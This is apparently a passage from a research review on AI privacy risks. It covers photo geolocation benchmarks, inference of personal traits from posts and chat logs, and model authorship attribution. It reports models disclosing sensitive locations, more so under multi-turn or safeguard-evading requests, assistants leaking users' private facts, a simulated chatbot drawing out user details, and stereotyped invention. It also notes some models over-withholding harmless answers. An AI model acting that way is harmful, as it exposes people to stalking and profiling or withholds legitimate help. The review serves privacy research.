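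The sample was also unusually visible online, with 33 of the 43 people named on a company website. The agents relied on a Swiss public building register to check whether an address was a single home or a block of flats, and not every country has an equivalent. Thees and colleagues ran each case only once and did not measure how well a human investigator would do with the same data.

Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24, or about $5.35 per correct name, counting failures. Data brokers sell location records on a far larger scale, and Thees and colleagues cite one dataset covering 12 million American phones. Running the agents on all of them at the same price would cost about $27 million, so identifying a few chosen targets is much more affordable than identifying everyone in the dataset.

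## How precisely can models tell where a photograph was taken?

A photograph can reveal where someone was even if the file contains no GPS coordinates. The best general-purpose models of late 2026 place nearly a quarter of outdoor photos within a kilometre of where they were taken, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). The paper tested models on 6,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without web searches or any data stored in the file.

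| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |

A model's median error is the distance within which half of its guesses fall. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 gets within a kilometre 1.7 times as often. For someone looking for a particular house, how often a model gets that close matters more than its median error.

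Anthropic left out pictures that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups, so these shares would be lower for all the photos people post. Many of the Flickr photos have been public for years, so the models might have memorized some of them. Anthropic checked this with photos from after the models' training data ended and got similar results.

An independent test for the investigative group Bellingcat supports this. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) tested models on 52 photos that had never appeared online. Several models placed at least 10 of them (19%) within a kilometre, although with so few photos the true rate behind a score of 10 could plausibly be between 11% and 32%. The best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none could reliably find the exact spot.

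### Scoring a guess

Researchers measure the error of a guess as its distance from the true location along the Earth's surface. They report the median or mean error, or the share of guesses within a given radius, commonly 1 km for a street, 25 km for a city, 200 km for a region and 750 km for a country. A few guesses on the wrong continent can make the mean much larger than the median. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 had a median error of 183 km and a mean error of 681 km on Street View images.

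Some tests use the points system of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where Street View images come from. This system gives nearly the same score to guesses 500 m and 5 km away. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which reducing the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as reducing it from 500 km to 50 km.

### What a photograph gives away

People were locating photographs long before computers could. In 1906, the explorer Frederick Cook offered a picture as proof that he had climbed Denali, but his claim was discredited, partly because the picture showed a different mountain. Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *GeoRC*. To record how experts do this today, they asked three top GeoGuessr players, including the reigning world champion, to write down their evidence for 500 Street View scenes.

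The players most often cited infrastructure, such as utility poles and roadside posts, followed by vegetation and architecture. They also used road markings, the language on signs, terrain, soil and vehicles. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how the champion combined several clues, none of which would have been enough alone. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it down to northern Portugal or Galicia. The road signs were of a kind common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia.

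Models can list similar clues, but the lists are much less reliable than the models' guesses. Talreja and colleagues scored how well each explanation matched an expert's, from 0 to 100. Experts averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18 by inventing plausible evidence, and small open models scored only slightly higher, at 22 to 29. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise a place first and then look for evidence to support the guess. A model's stated reasons are therefore a poor way to check its answer.

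Anthropic describes its models as "approaching superhuman" on outdoor photos, based on a comparison with GeoGuessr players in the top 0.01%, who had a median error of 151 km in an earlier study. But the players were tested on Street View, which often shows an unremarkable stretch of road, while the models were tested on photos people took, and people tend to photograph things worth seeing. On the other hand, the players could look around and move through the scene, and the models could not.

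Talreja and colleagues tested human experts and models on scenes drawn from the same pool. The three experts named the right country 90 to 97% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 91% of the time. The experts' percentages appear to come from 150 shared scenes and the models' from all 500. The models tested are now well behind the frontier, so the newest ones may have caught up with the champions, but Anthropic's comparison doesn't establish that.

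### From matching photos to general-purpose models

In 2008, James Hays and Alexei Efros published Im2GPS, the first system to use machine learning to estimate a location from a single image. It looked for similar pictures in a large collection of photos with known coordinates and based its estimate on their locations. In 2016, Google's PlaNet instead divided the Earth into cells and learned to pick the right one. Small cells give more precise answers than large ones but contain too few photos to learn from. PIGEON, a 2024 system from Stanford, also used cells but built on a model that had already learned to match images with captions. Its creators claimed that it beat the best GeoGuessr players.

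All three were specialised systems that needed large sets of photos with known locations. General-purpose models turned out to have much of the same ability without that training. The Georgia Tech group's tests, published in *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024), suggested that GPT-4's vision model could do more than recognise cities and famous monuments. Alan Ritter, another member of the group, recalls OpenAI saying that the model could do little more than that.

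In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, which could zoom in on parts of a picture and search the web while working on an answer. Using it to locate photos became a viral trend. That month, Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat wrote that models had "improved dramatically" at the task since 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). But in August 2025, Bellingcat found GPT-5 considerably worse at it than the older o4-mini-high. An account republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a city street that the older model identified correctly and GPT-5 placed in the wrong country.

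Accuracy depends heavily on the photos. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four datasets. GPT-4.1, the best overall, placed 61% of images resembling social-media posts within a kilometre, but only 23% and 19% of the images in two sets of Flickr photos. It placed just 11.6% of street scenes from around the world within 100 km.

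Grainge and colleagues stress the 61% figure as a privacy concern, but it is probably too high for most personal photos. About 85% of the images in that dataset contain readable text, and about half come from the United States. Anthropic's much newer models scored 24% on Flickr photos, and the difference is probably due more to the photos than to the models.

### Recognising the photographer

Specialised systems still appear to lead on some standard benchmarks, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that much of the lead comes from a flaw in the tests. In OpenStreetView-5M, a large street-level benchmark, 98% of the test images come from photographers who also contributed to the training set. One person's photos tend to share a camera, a style and a region, so a system can get the place right by recognising whose photo it is, much as the keyboard classifiers relied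 on features of particular laptops.

Jiang and colleagues divided the data again so that no photographer appeared on both sides, then retrained the specialised systems or gave them the new set of photos to search. This table gives the share of 5,000 test images for which each system named the right country:

| System | Type | Standard test | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | Specialised | 73.6% | 46.9% |
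| GeoRanker | Specialised | 70.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General-purpose | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Having less training data does not explain the drop. When the researchers removed the same number of images at random, PLONK's accuracy hardly changed.

Some of the 4,536 Flickr photos in the YFCC4k test set were also in the collection that the specialised systems search. With the full collection, GeoRanker placed 32.7% of the test photos within a kilometre. When the researchers removed the duplicates and all the test photographers' other pictures, this fell to 12.1%. When they removed the duplicates and enough random photos to shrink the collection to the same size, it was 25.1%. More than half of the original score therefore depended on the collection containing the test photo or others by the same photographer. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24.3%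 within a kilometre, close to what Anthropic's best models achieved on a different selection of Flickr photos.

The general-purpose models may also have this problem. Google and OpenAI don't publish their training data, which may well include some of these photos or others by the same people. Jiang and colleagues treat the models as free of the problem because the models don't use the benchmark's training set, but that doesn't rule it out. The best evidence against memorization as the main explanation comes from Anthropic's newer photos and Bellingcat's unpublished ones.

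### Models against ordinary people

Few people who might misuse a photo are GeoGuessr champions, so the comparison between models and ordinary people matters more for privacy. In the test by Jay and colleagues, people had a median error of 3,624 km, about 20 times o1's.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic comparison, using 500 photos they took on iPhones in six parts of California. Many were staged to look like selfies or everyday pictures around the home. Thirteen models tried to locate the photos, as did 268 people recruited online, who had little or no experience at the task. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 m, the distance in California's legal definition of precise geolocation.

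| | Photos answered | Median error when answering | Within 564 m, of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The median errors favour models that abstain. GPT-4o has by far the lowest, but it answered only 13% of the time, presumably on easier photos. The last column is fairer because it counts unanswered photos as failures. On that measure, the best models still do about three times as well as people.

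Luo and colleagues also combine these measures into one score. If a model answers a share *r* of the photos, with median error *m* and mean error *d* in kilometres, and the Earth has *A* square kilometres of land, the score in bits is

*H*(*r*) + *r* log₂(*A* / π*md*),

where *H*(*r*) = −*r* log₂ *r* − (1 − *r*) log₂(1 − *r*). (The paper multiplies the result by 100.) The second part measures how far the answers narrow down the map. GPT-5 scores 16.3 bits and people score 13.1. But *H*(*r*) gives the biggest bonus to a model that answers exactly half the time, which has nothing to do with how much it reveals. Without that term the scores are 15.6 and 13.0, a gap of 2.6 bits, which corresponds to narrowing the search to an area about one-sixth as large.

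Average precision was 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes than for portraits taken elsewhere. The models did worst on photos in which the clues appeared only in reflections, precisely locating an average of just 3.5% of them. These photos were modelled on a 2019 case in which a stalker found a Japanese singer's address from reflections in her eyes. The results are for 2025 models and may not hold for later ones.

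### Indoor scenes and unfamiliar places

We can infer little from these results about photos taken indoors. Anthropic's claim covers only outdoor pictures, and indoor photos often show no view, vegetation or street furniture. *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, 2026) describes a tool for interiors and suggests that even the height of someone's towels could help identify their home. Such details might help match a room to another picture of the same room, but this isn't evidence that a model could locate an unknown bedroom.

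Models also do worse in places that people seldom photograph. The street-level benchmark covers 225 countries and territories and includes many rural areas, which helps explain why GPT-4.1 placed only 11.6% of its photos within 100 km of the true location. Errors also lean towards better-known places. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 correctly placed a photo of a Cape Town pub called the Stag's Head, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. More broadly, an earlier study by Huang and colleagues found that models often placed city scenes from developing countries in developed ones.

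The choice of test photos can hide such gaps. Jay and colleagues used only photos from towns and cities with at least 50,000 people, and GeoGuessr scenes exist only where Street View has coverage. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim built the KoreaGEO benchmark to examine one country in more detail. It covers four kinds of area and nine types of place, and the preprint, *Toward Reliable VLM*, reports 1,080 images. It also includes Korean captions in two styles, because people rarely post photos without text, which may narrow down the location further.

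### Deciding how much to disclose

A model that refused every request to locate a photo would block harmless questions about landmarks, but one that answered every request would expose people who never meant to share their location. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell these two kinds of request apart. Its standard was contextual integrity, the view that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, someone posing in front of a famous building has probably accepted that viewers will know where it is, while someone photographed at a protest may not have agreed to be located.

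The benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, consists of 1,200 photos selected from more than 100,000 in public datasets because they contained something sensitive, such as people, political events or private spaces. For each photo, annotators answered six questions, including whether a face was visible and whether the photographer seemed to want to show the location. They then chose whether a model should reveal the exact place, only the city or country, or at most a very rough area. Their guidelines, which drew on privacy and human-rights law, told them to choose the least specific option for politically sensitive events, unlawful behaviour and children. On 200 photos that two people labelled separately, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

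Yang and colleagues gave 14 models two tasks. In the first, a multiple-choice task with a summary of the guidelines, the best model picked the right level of disclosure 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In the second, a user simply asked where the photo was taken, and no model matched the annotators more than half the time.

| Model | Right level | Too specific | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
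| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% |

o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 made opposite mistakes, though they look equally good in the first column. For photos whose location the annotators wanted withheld, GPT-5 gave a more specific answer than it should have 83.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 20.4% of the time. But Claude also withheld many locations that the annotators thought harmless.

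In a single answer, o3 gave an exact location for 35% of the photos whose photographers did not seem to want to share one. This rose to 97% when the conversation continued over several turns. Requests designed to get around safeguards raised GPT-5's rate of overly specific answers to 61% but lowered o3's to 11%. Larger models were better at locating photos but no better at deciding what to reveal. GPT-4.1-mini often did better than GPT-4.1, probably because it was less confident in its guesses and so gave more vague answers.

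These percentages measure how specific the answers were, regardless of whether they were correct. In the longer conversations, o3 got within a kilometre for only 31% of all photos, so many of the exact locations it gave were probably wrong. A wrong address does not expose the photographer, though it could lead someone to a stranger's home. The photos were also chosen because they were sensitive, so GPT-5's 47.6% is not an estimate for ordinary photos.

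A deeper problem is that the benchmark's labels don't account for who receives the information, which contextual integrity depends on. A woman trying to remember where she took an old holiday photo should get a different answer from a man using the same photo to find her. The labels also record what annotators thought the photographers wanted, since nobody asked the photographers. VLM-GeoPrivacy is therefore better evidence that models miss obvious signs of sensitivity than that any particular answer violated someone's privacy.

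### Journalists, rescuers and stalkers

Bellingcat's work depends on finding out where pictures were taken, often to check claims about wars. Its journalists can use a model to narrow the search to a town and then confirm the exact place themselves. Higgins compares the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, since someone still has to check the result. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* also warns about relying on models for fact-checking. Grainge and colleagues list disaster response, navigation and geography teaching as other uses for geolocation.

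The same ability helps people with worse intentions. The campaign group Privacy International set out the dangers in its February 2026 report *Nowhere to Hide?* The report came from a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and carried out with the University of Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology. Grainge and colleagues work mainly at the same three universities. The report presents the project's tests of how well models locate images, then covers stalking, the publication of people's addresses, discriminatory policing and companies profiting from locations that users never gave them. It also warns that people may stay away from protests if any picture of the crowd could reveal where they were.

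Even the best models miss by more than a kilometre on about three-quarters of Flickr photos, so the evidence does not support the claim in Privacy International's summary that models can determine where "any given photo" was taken. But a stalker rarely has just one photo. If a model has an independent 23.7% chance of getting within a kilometre on each photo, it has a 93% chance of doing so on at least one of ten. The true figure may be lower because one person's photos have a lot in common. The stalker would also have to work out which guess was right, though someone who already knows the target's city can immediately reject most of the wrong ones.

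Anthropic ran its test because intelligence agencies and armies also use photos to find people. It argues that the cost of skilled analysts has protected many potential targets more than secrecy has, which is another example of practical obscurity. Postma and Ramalho instead stress the danger of errors in military use, where a guess that identifies the right town but the wrong building can kill people.

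## What personal facts can a model infer from ordinary text?

Text can reveal a writer's location as readily as a photograph can. Suppose someone posts, "Spent an hour digging the car out, and by lunchtime somebody had moved my space saver." The post contains no place name for a text anonymizer to remove. But a space saver is an old chair or traffic cone that marks a parking spot someone has cleared of snow. The custom is best known in a handful of American cities. People in Chicago call it "dibs" and people in Pittsburgh say "parking chair," so someone who writes "space saver" probably lives in Boston.

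Anyone who knows about the custom could make this inference. Older author-profiling software needed labelled training texts and usually covered only age and gender. A language model has broad general knowledge, so it can look for many kinds of facts without labelled training texts.

### What GPT-4 inferred about Reddit users

Staab and colleagues ran the first thorough test of this ability in a 2023 paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They took 520 public profiles from Reddit, a discussion site where most people use pseudonyms, and asked nine models to infer eight kinds of personal facts. GPT-4 did best, getting 85.5% of the facts right on its first guess and 95.2% within three.

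GPT-4's first-guess accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Sex made up about a quarter of the answers, which raises the overall average. It also raises the three-guess accuracy, because three guesses will almost always include the right answer when there are only two options. If all eight kinds of facts counted equally, first-guess accuracy would be 81%.

The models' speed and low cost compared with human labour may matter more than their accuracy. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as people and took a 240th of the time. The researchers' own labelling took about 112 hours, and at that ratio the models would finish it in less than half an hour.

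Reddit doesn't record its users' income or birthplace, so the researchers had to read the profiles and guess the right answers. They kept only the labels they rated at least "quite certain". They could also search the web and see which forums a person had posted in, while the models saw only the comments. The researchers didn't check their labels with the Reddit users, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful reader. If the reader and the model both assumed that a plumber was a man, the answer counted as correct even if the plumber was a woman. If the model noticed something the reader had missed, its answer could count as wrong.

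The labels also cover only about two of the eight facts per person, because the researchers could not guess the rest with enough confidence. The study doesn't measure GPT-4's accuracy on those. About a quarter of the labels had the lowest difficulty rating, often because the writer had more or less stated the fact. But GPT-4 could also infer less obvious facts. In one test, it scored 85% on the easiest labels and 78% on the next two difficulty levels.

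### Fictional people with known facts

Other researchers could not repeat the test on the same profiles, because publishing them would have exposed the people who wrote them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues therefore created SynthPAI, a public dataset about 300 fictional people (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). Language models played these characters in 103 Reddit-style discussions and were instructed to write in character without stating the characters' personal facts. Forty people tried to tell the resulting comments from real ones and were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

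GPT-4 again scored highest, this time among 18 models, at 76%. Models generally scored about 10 points lower than on the real profiles, partly because real people sometimes state their age or city outright.

SynthPAI has known answers, but it can't show how often a text misleads a careful reader. A human reader's conclusions matched the characters' facts 83% of the time, and the researchers kept only the labels that matched. GPT-4 also generated the characters and their writing styles, so it may easily recognise the way it portrays a nurse or a student.

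### Automated profiling

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of AI agents that chooses which facts to record. It produced an average of 86 facts about each of 250 very active Reddit users, including health problems and family troubles. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, each profile cost $0.59 and took 30 seconds, while a person needed about an hour.

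This table compares first-guess accuracy for GPT-4 and GPT-5 when they read all of a person's comments in one request, and for AutoProfiler running on GPT-5:

| Fact | GPT-4, real Reddit profiles | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
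| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

SynthPAI came out before GPT-5, so GPT-5 may have seen it in training. The results for real Reddit users are harder to judge. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's inferences and accepted every one that the system had rated as likely. But their only evidence was the users' posts, so the check again measures agreement.

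Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, found no advantage for agents over a single request, although the table suggests a clear one. They ran both methods on GPT-4o and accepted broader answers, such as a region containing the right city. AutoProfiler scored 88.3% on SynthPAI and the single request scored 88.7%.

Khan and colleagues also tested the methods without relying on human-guessed labels. They used 208 real Reddit users who had declared their age and sex in the tags next to their usernames, and removed comments that stated these facts directly. Among the 143 users for whom every method gave usable answers, the single request was right 94.8% of the time. This shows that models can score highly when the right answers come from the users themselves. However, an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, which makes the task easier, and people who display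 their age and sex may also write about them more than others do.

Most of a person's posts contributed little to the inferences. The posts that Khan and colleagues' system cited as evidence made up about 3% of a typical history, or roughly 13 comments for someone with 450. From those posts alone, a model inferred the right age or sex 52% of the time. It was right 7.5% of the time when given the same number of random posts, presumably because it usually gave no answer.

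Larger models tend to be better at inferring personal facts from text than smaller ones from the same family, according to *On the Privacy of LLMs*, but a good small model can beat a larger one from another developer. These scores don't measure whether a model can name the writer, which is a separate task.

### Chat histories

Datasets for this kind of research consist mostly of social-media posts, as *SPARC* (2026) points out. People may reveal different things to a chatbot. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Zaman and Garimella collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which people described themselves in demographic terms, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer those three facts from the rest.

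They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. The country score probably overstates what subtle clues can reveal. The filter screened for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so place names may have stayed in the text, and anyone writing in Portuguese was almost certainly Brazilian.

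A chatbot could also steer a conversation to draw out such facts. Staab and colleagues simulated one that tried to learn its users' location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot got the location right 60% of the time. It got the sex right 68% of the time, which is not far above chance.

### What an assistant reveals about its user

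An AI assistant that remembers private facts about its user can indirectly reveal them in messages to other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that books a work trip for someone with diabetes. The assistant asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, and the coordinator can guess the diagnosis from these requests.

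Huang and colleagues tested five assistants with fictional users, on tasks that did not require revealing the sensitive fact. A second model read each message and made three guesses about the user. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted its success rate on messages from assistants that had no sensitive facts in memory. All the assistants in this table had instructions to protect privacy:

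| Assistant | Named the fact | Let the reader infer it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Each rate measures how often at least one of five messages revealed the fact, so a single message would reveal it less often. The first column also depends on a narrow list of words. For example, a message that mentioned carrying insulin did not count as naming diabetes, although most readers would easily infer it.

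Repeated contact with an assistant can reveal more. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested what an outsider could learn about a user by sending the user's assistant ordinary requests and seeing only its replies and actions. Its method recovered stored facts about the user with an F1 score of 0.619, compared with 0.100 for the best earlier method. The first reply alone revealed almost nothing, and most of the evidence came from later ones. On three commercial memory services, the average score was 0.500. That test used only 20 facts per service, all about fictional users, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had stored those facts.

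### Inference and stereotype

A model can be right about someone without having learned anything about them from the text. The difference is easiest to see in the rule for updating odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | trait) / P(text | no trait).

The fraction at the end is how many times as likely a person with the trait is to write the text as a person without it. It is large when the text contains "space saver" and the trait is living in Boston. If it is close to 1, the text is hardly evidence, and a confident answer must come from assumptions about people in general.

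Such assumptions can still produce fairly high accuracy. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers were 697 men and 360 women. Suppose half of the men and a third of the women had asked about programming. A model that guessed that everyone who asked about programming was a man would be right about 74% of the time, but wrong about all 120 women in that group.

The real model made many errors like this. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed 95% of the Indians in the right country but only 53% of the Pakistanis. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 113 times out of 124. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of its explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that people who write about technical topics are men, people with technical skill are Westerners, people who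 write fluent English are Americans, and people with contemporary interests are young. The work on photographs showed that models' explanations are not always reliable, but here the errors are consistent with the explanations.

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no real evidence about the writer. The models were asked for the writer's gender, race, class and education, and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 nearly always answered, most often describing a well-off, educated white man in a city. GPT-5 almost always declined, although it did well on SynthPAI, where the text did contain evidence. Because the researchers asked for guesses, the test partly measures how willing a model is to answer a question that the text gives it no basis for answering.

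Models also make up details about their users when they write something personal. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional person and asked for text such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims had no support in the three facts, according to a judging model whose ratings closely matched a human checker's. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes and 31.1% were pure invention. Some invention was unavoidable, since nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts without it. But even when the task was to choose a birthday gift, 27% of the claims were unsupported.

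### When the inference is wrong

People seem to be more uncomfortable with wrong inferences about them than with accurate ones, even though a wrong guess reveals nothing true. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats. The users rated 166 of them accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of those (9%). They rated about 34 inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 (roughly two-thirds). With so few people the percentages are rough, but the difference is large. In one case, the system had treated a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the user. In another, it had mistaken a single request for a habit.

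Wrong guesses do more damage when someone acts on them. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertising systems could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. A Pakistani engineer misclassified as American might see jobs she can't apply for and miss ones she can, without learning why. Stored guesses can also persist. In a small pilot by Sun and colleagues, the models that added inferences fastest later removed only 0.4% to 5% of them, although their instructions told them to preserve earlier details.

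The worst cases would involve rare traits. Suppose a government uses a model to search for members of a religious minority that makes up 1% of the population, and the model correctly classifies 90% of members and 90% of everyone else. Out of every 1,000 people, it would flag 9 members and 99 non-members, and all 108 could face the same treatment.

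## Can a model name the author of an unsigned text?

A writer's age, job and home city narrow down who they might be, but their writing habits can sometimes identify them directly. Stylometry means identifying an author by measuring such habits. Its classic success was with the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed 12 of the essays, and historians disputed their authorship for more than a century.

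In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words to infer whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed Federalist papers. Hamilton and Madison wrote about the same subjects, so their topics did little to distinguish them. Mosteller and Wallace concentrated on small words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which people choose without much thought. In his known writing, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, while Madison used it only about 0.2 times.

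At those rates, a 2,000-word essay by Hamilton would contain "upon" six times on average, and one by Madison 0.4 times. If the word turns up at random, the chance that an essay doesn't contain it is e^(−6), or 0.25%, for Hamilton and e^(−0.4), or 67%, for Madison. By the rule for updating odds, the absence of "upon" therefore multiplies the odds in Madison's favour by about 270. Words in real prose tend to appear in clusters, which makes a word's absence weaker evidence, and Mosteller and Wallace adjusted for this. They combined the evidence from about 30 words and concluded that Madison had very probably written all 12 essays.

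They only had to choose between two men, and they had plenty of known writing by each. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers behind the Netflix study, and several colleagues tried stylometry on 100,000 blogs. They set aside a few posts from a blog and had software identify which blog they came from. It was right more than 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for random guessing. When it could abstain, its precision rose above 80% and its recall fell by about half.

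Methods like these need a list of possible authors, because a classifier can only output a name on its list. They also need samples of each candidate's writing, because the classifier learns a candidate's habits only from those samples. Someone who finds an unsigned letter and has no suspects can't use these methods.

### One text and no list

Desai and colleagues did without both the list and the samples. They gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or other tools. The model could use only the text itself and whatever it had absorbed in training. The test covered 18,677 texts of six kinds, and the researchers first removed bylines and other direct statements of identity. The table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right author:

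| Kind of text | Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews for ICML 2020 | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Private reviews from six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
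| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Published peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The first row covers reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its scores allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Exact matching lowers Fable's score to 50.2%, but the researchers found few false matches when they inspected the looser ones, so 55% seems fair. The scoring for papers is more lenient, because naming any one co-author counted as correct.

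The last row understates how often the models can name the author of human writing, because it includes 770 published reviews that an AI-text detector labelled as AI-written. No model named the reviewer for more than 4% of those. Without them, Fable's score rises to 39%. Fable named the reviewer for 78% of the reviews from the Nature family of journals, which tend to use prominent experts.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and the newer model did almost twice as well on Reddit. Fable used a higher reasoning setting, but Opus hardly improved when the researchers tested it at that setting on a separate sample of Reddit comments. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the model itself.

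Every comment in the test had at least 200 words, and the researchers had Claude pick forums likely to contain long posts, so the 31% isn't an estimate for ordinary Reddit comments. Fable named the right user for 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. Prolific users also count more heavily in the 31% because they wrote more of the comments. When each user counts equally, the average falls to 24%, and Fable correctly named only 26% of the users even once.

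The Reddit test also requires the model to identify the account that posted the comment. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may write about different things in a different tone, and the test doesn't measure how well a model would link the two accounts. The ICML result is more informative here because reviewers are known mainly for their signed papers, and the models had to recognise them in a different kind of writing.

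### Could the models have seen the answers?

Signed texts from the web may have been in a model's training data, but the two private sets largely avoid this contamination because nobody had published those reviewers' names.

The other four sets consist of texts that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus can't have trained on them, yet it named the right user for 17% of the Reddit comments and a co-author for 35% of the papers. Fable came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Its stated training cutoff is June 2026, but a cutoff usually applies only to the main stage of training, so later stages could in principle have included newer texts. However, leaked answers can't explain why Fable did better on the private reviews than on Reddit comments or stories.

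The software around a model can also reveal who wrote a text. In an early run, Anthropic's coding tool passed the account holder's details to the model, which quoted that person's email address when it attributed a text they had written. Desai and colleagues then ran nearly all their tests through a programming interface that supplied no such details.

### Writers the model knows

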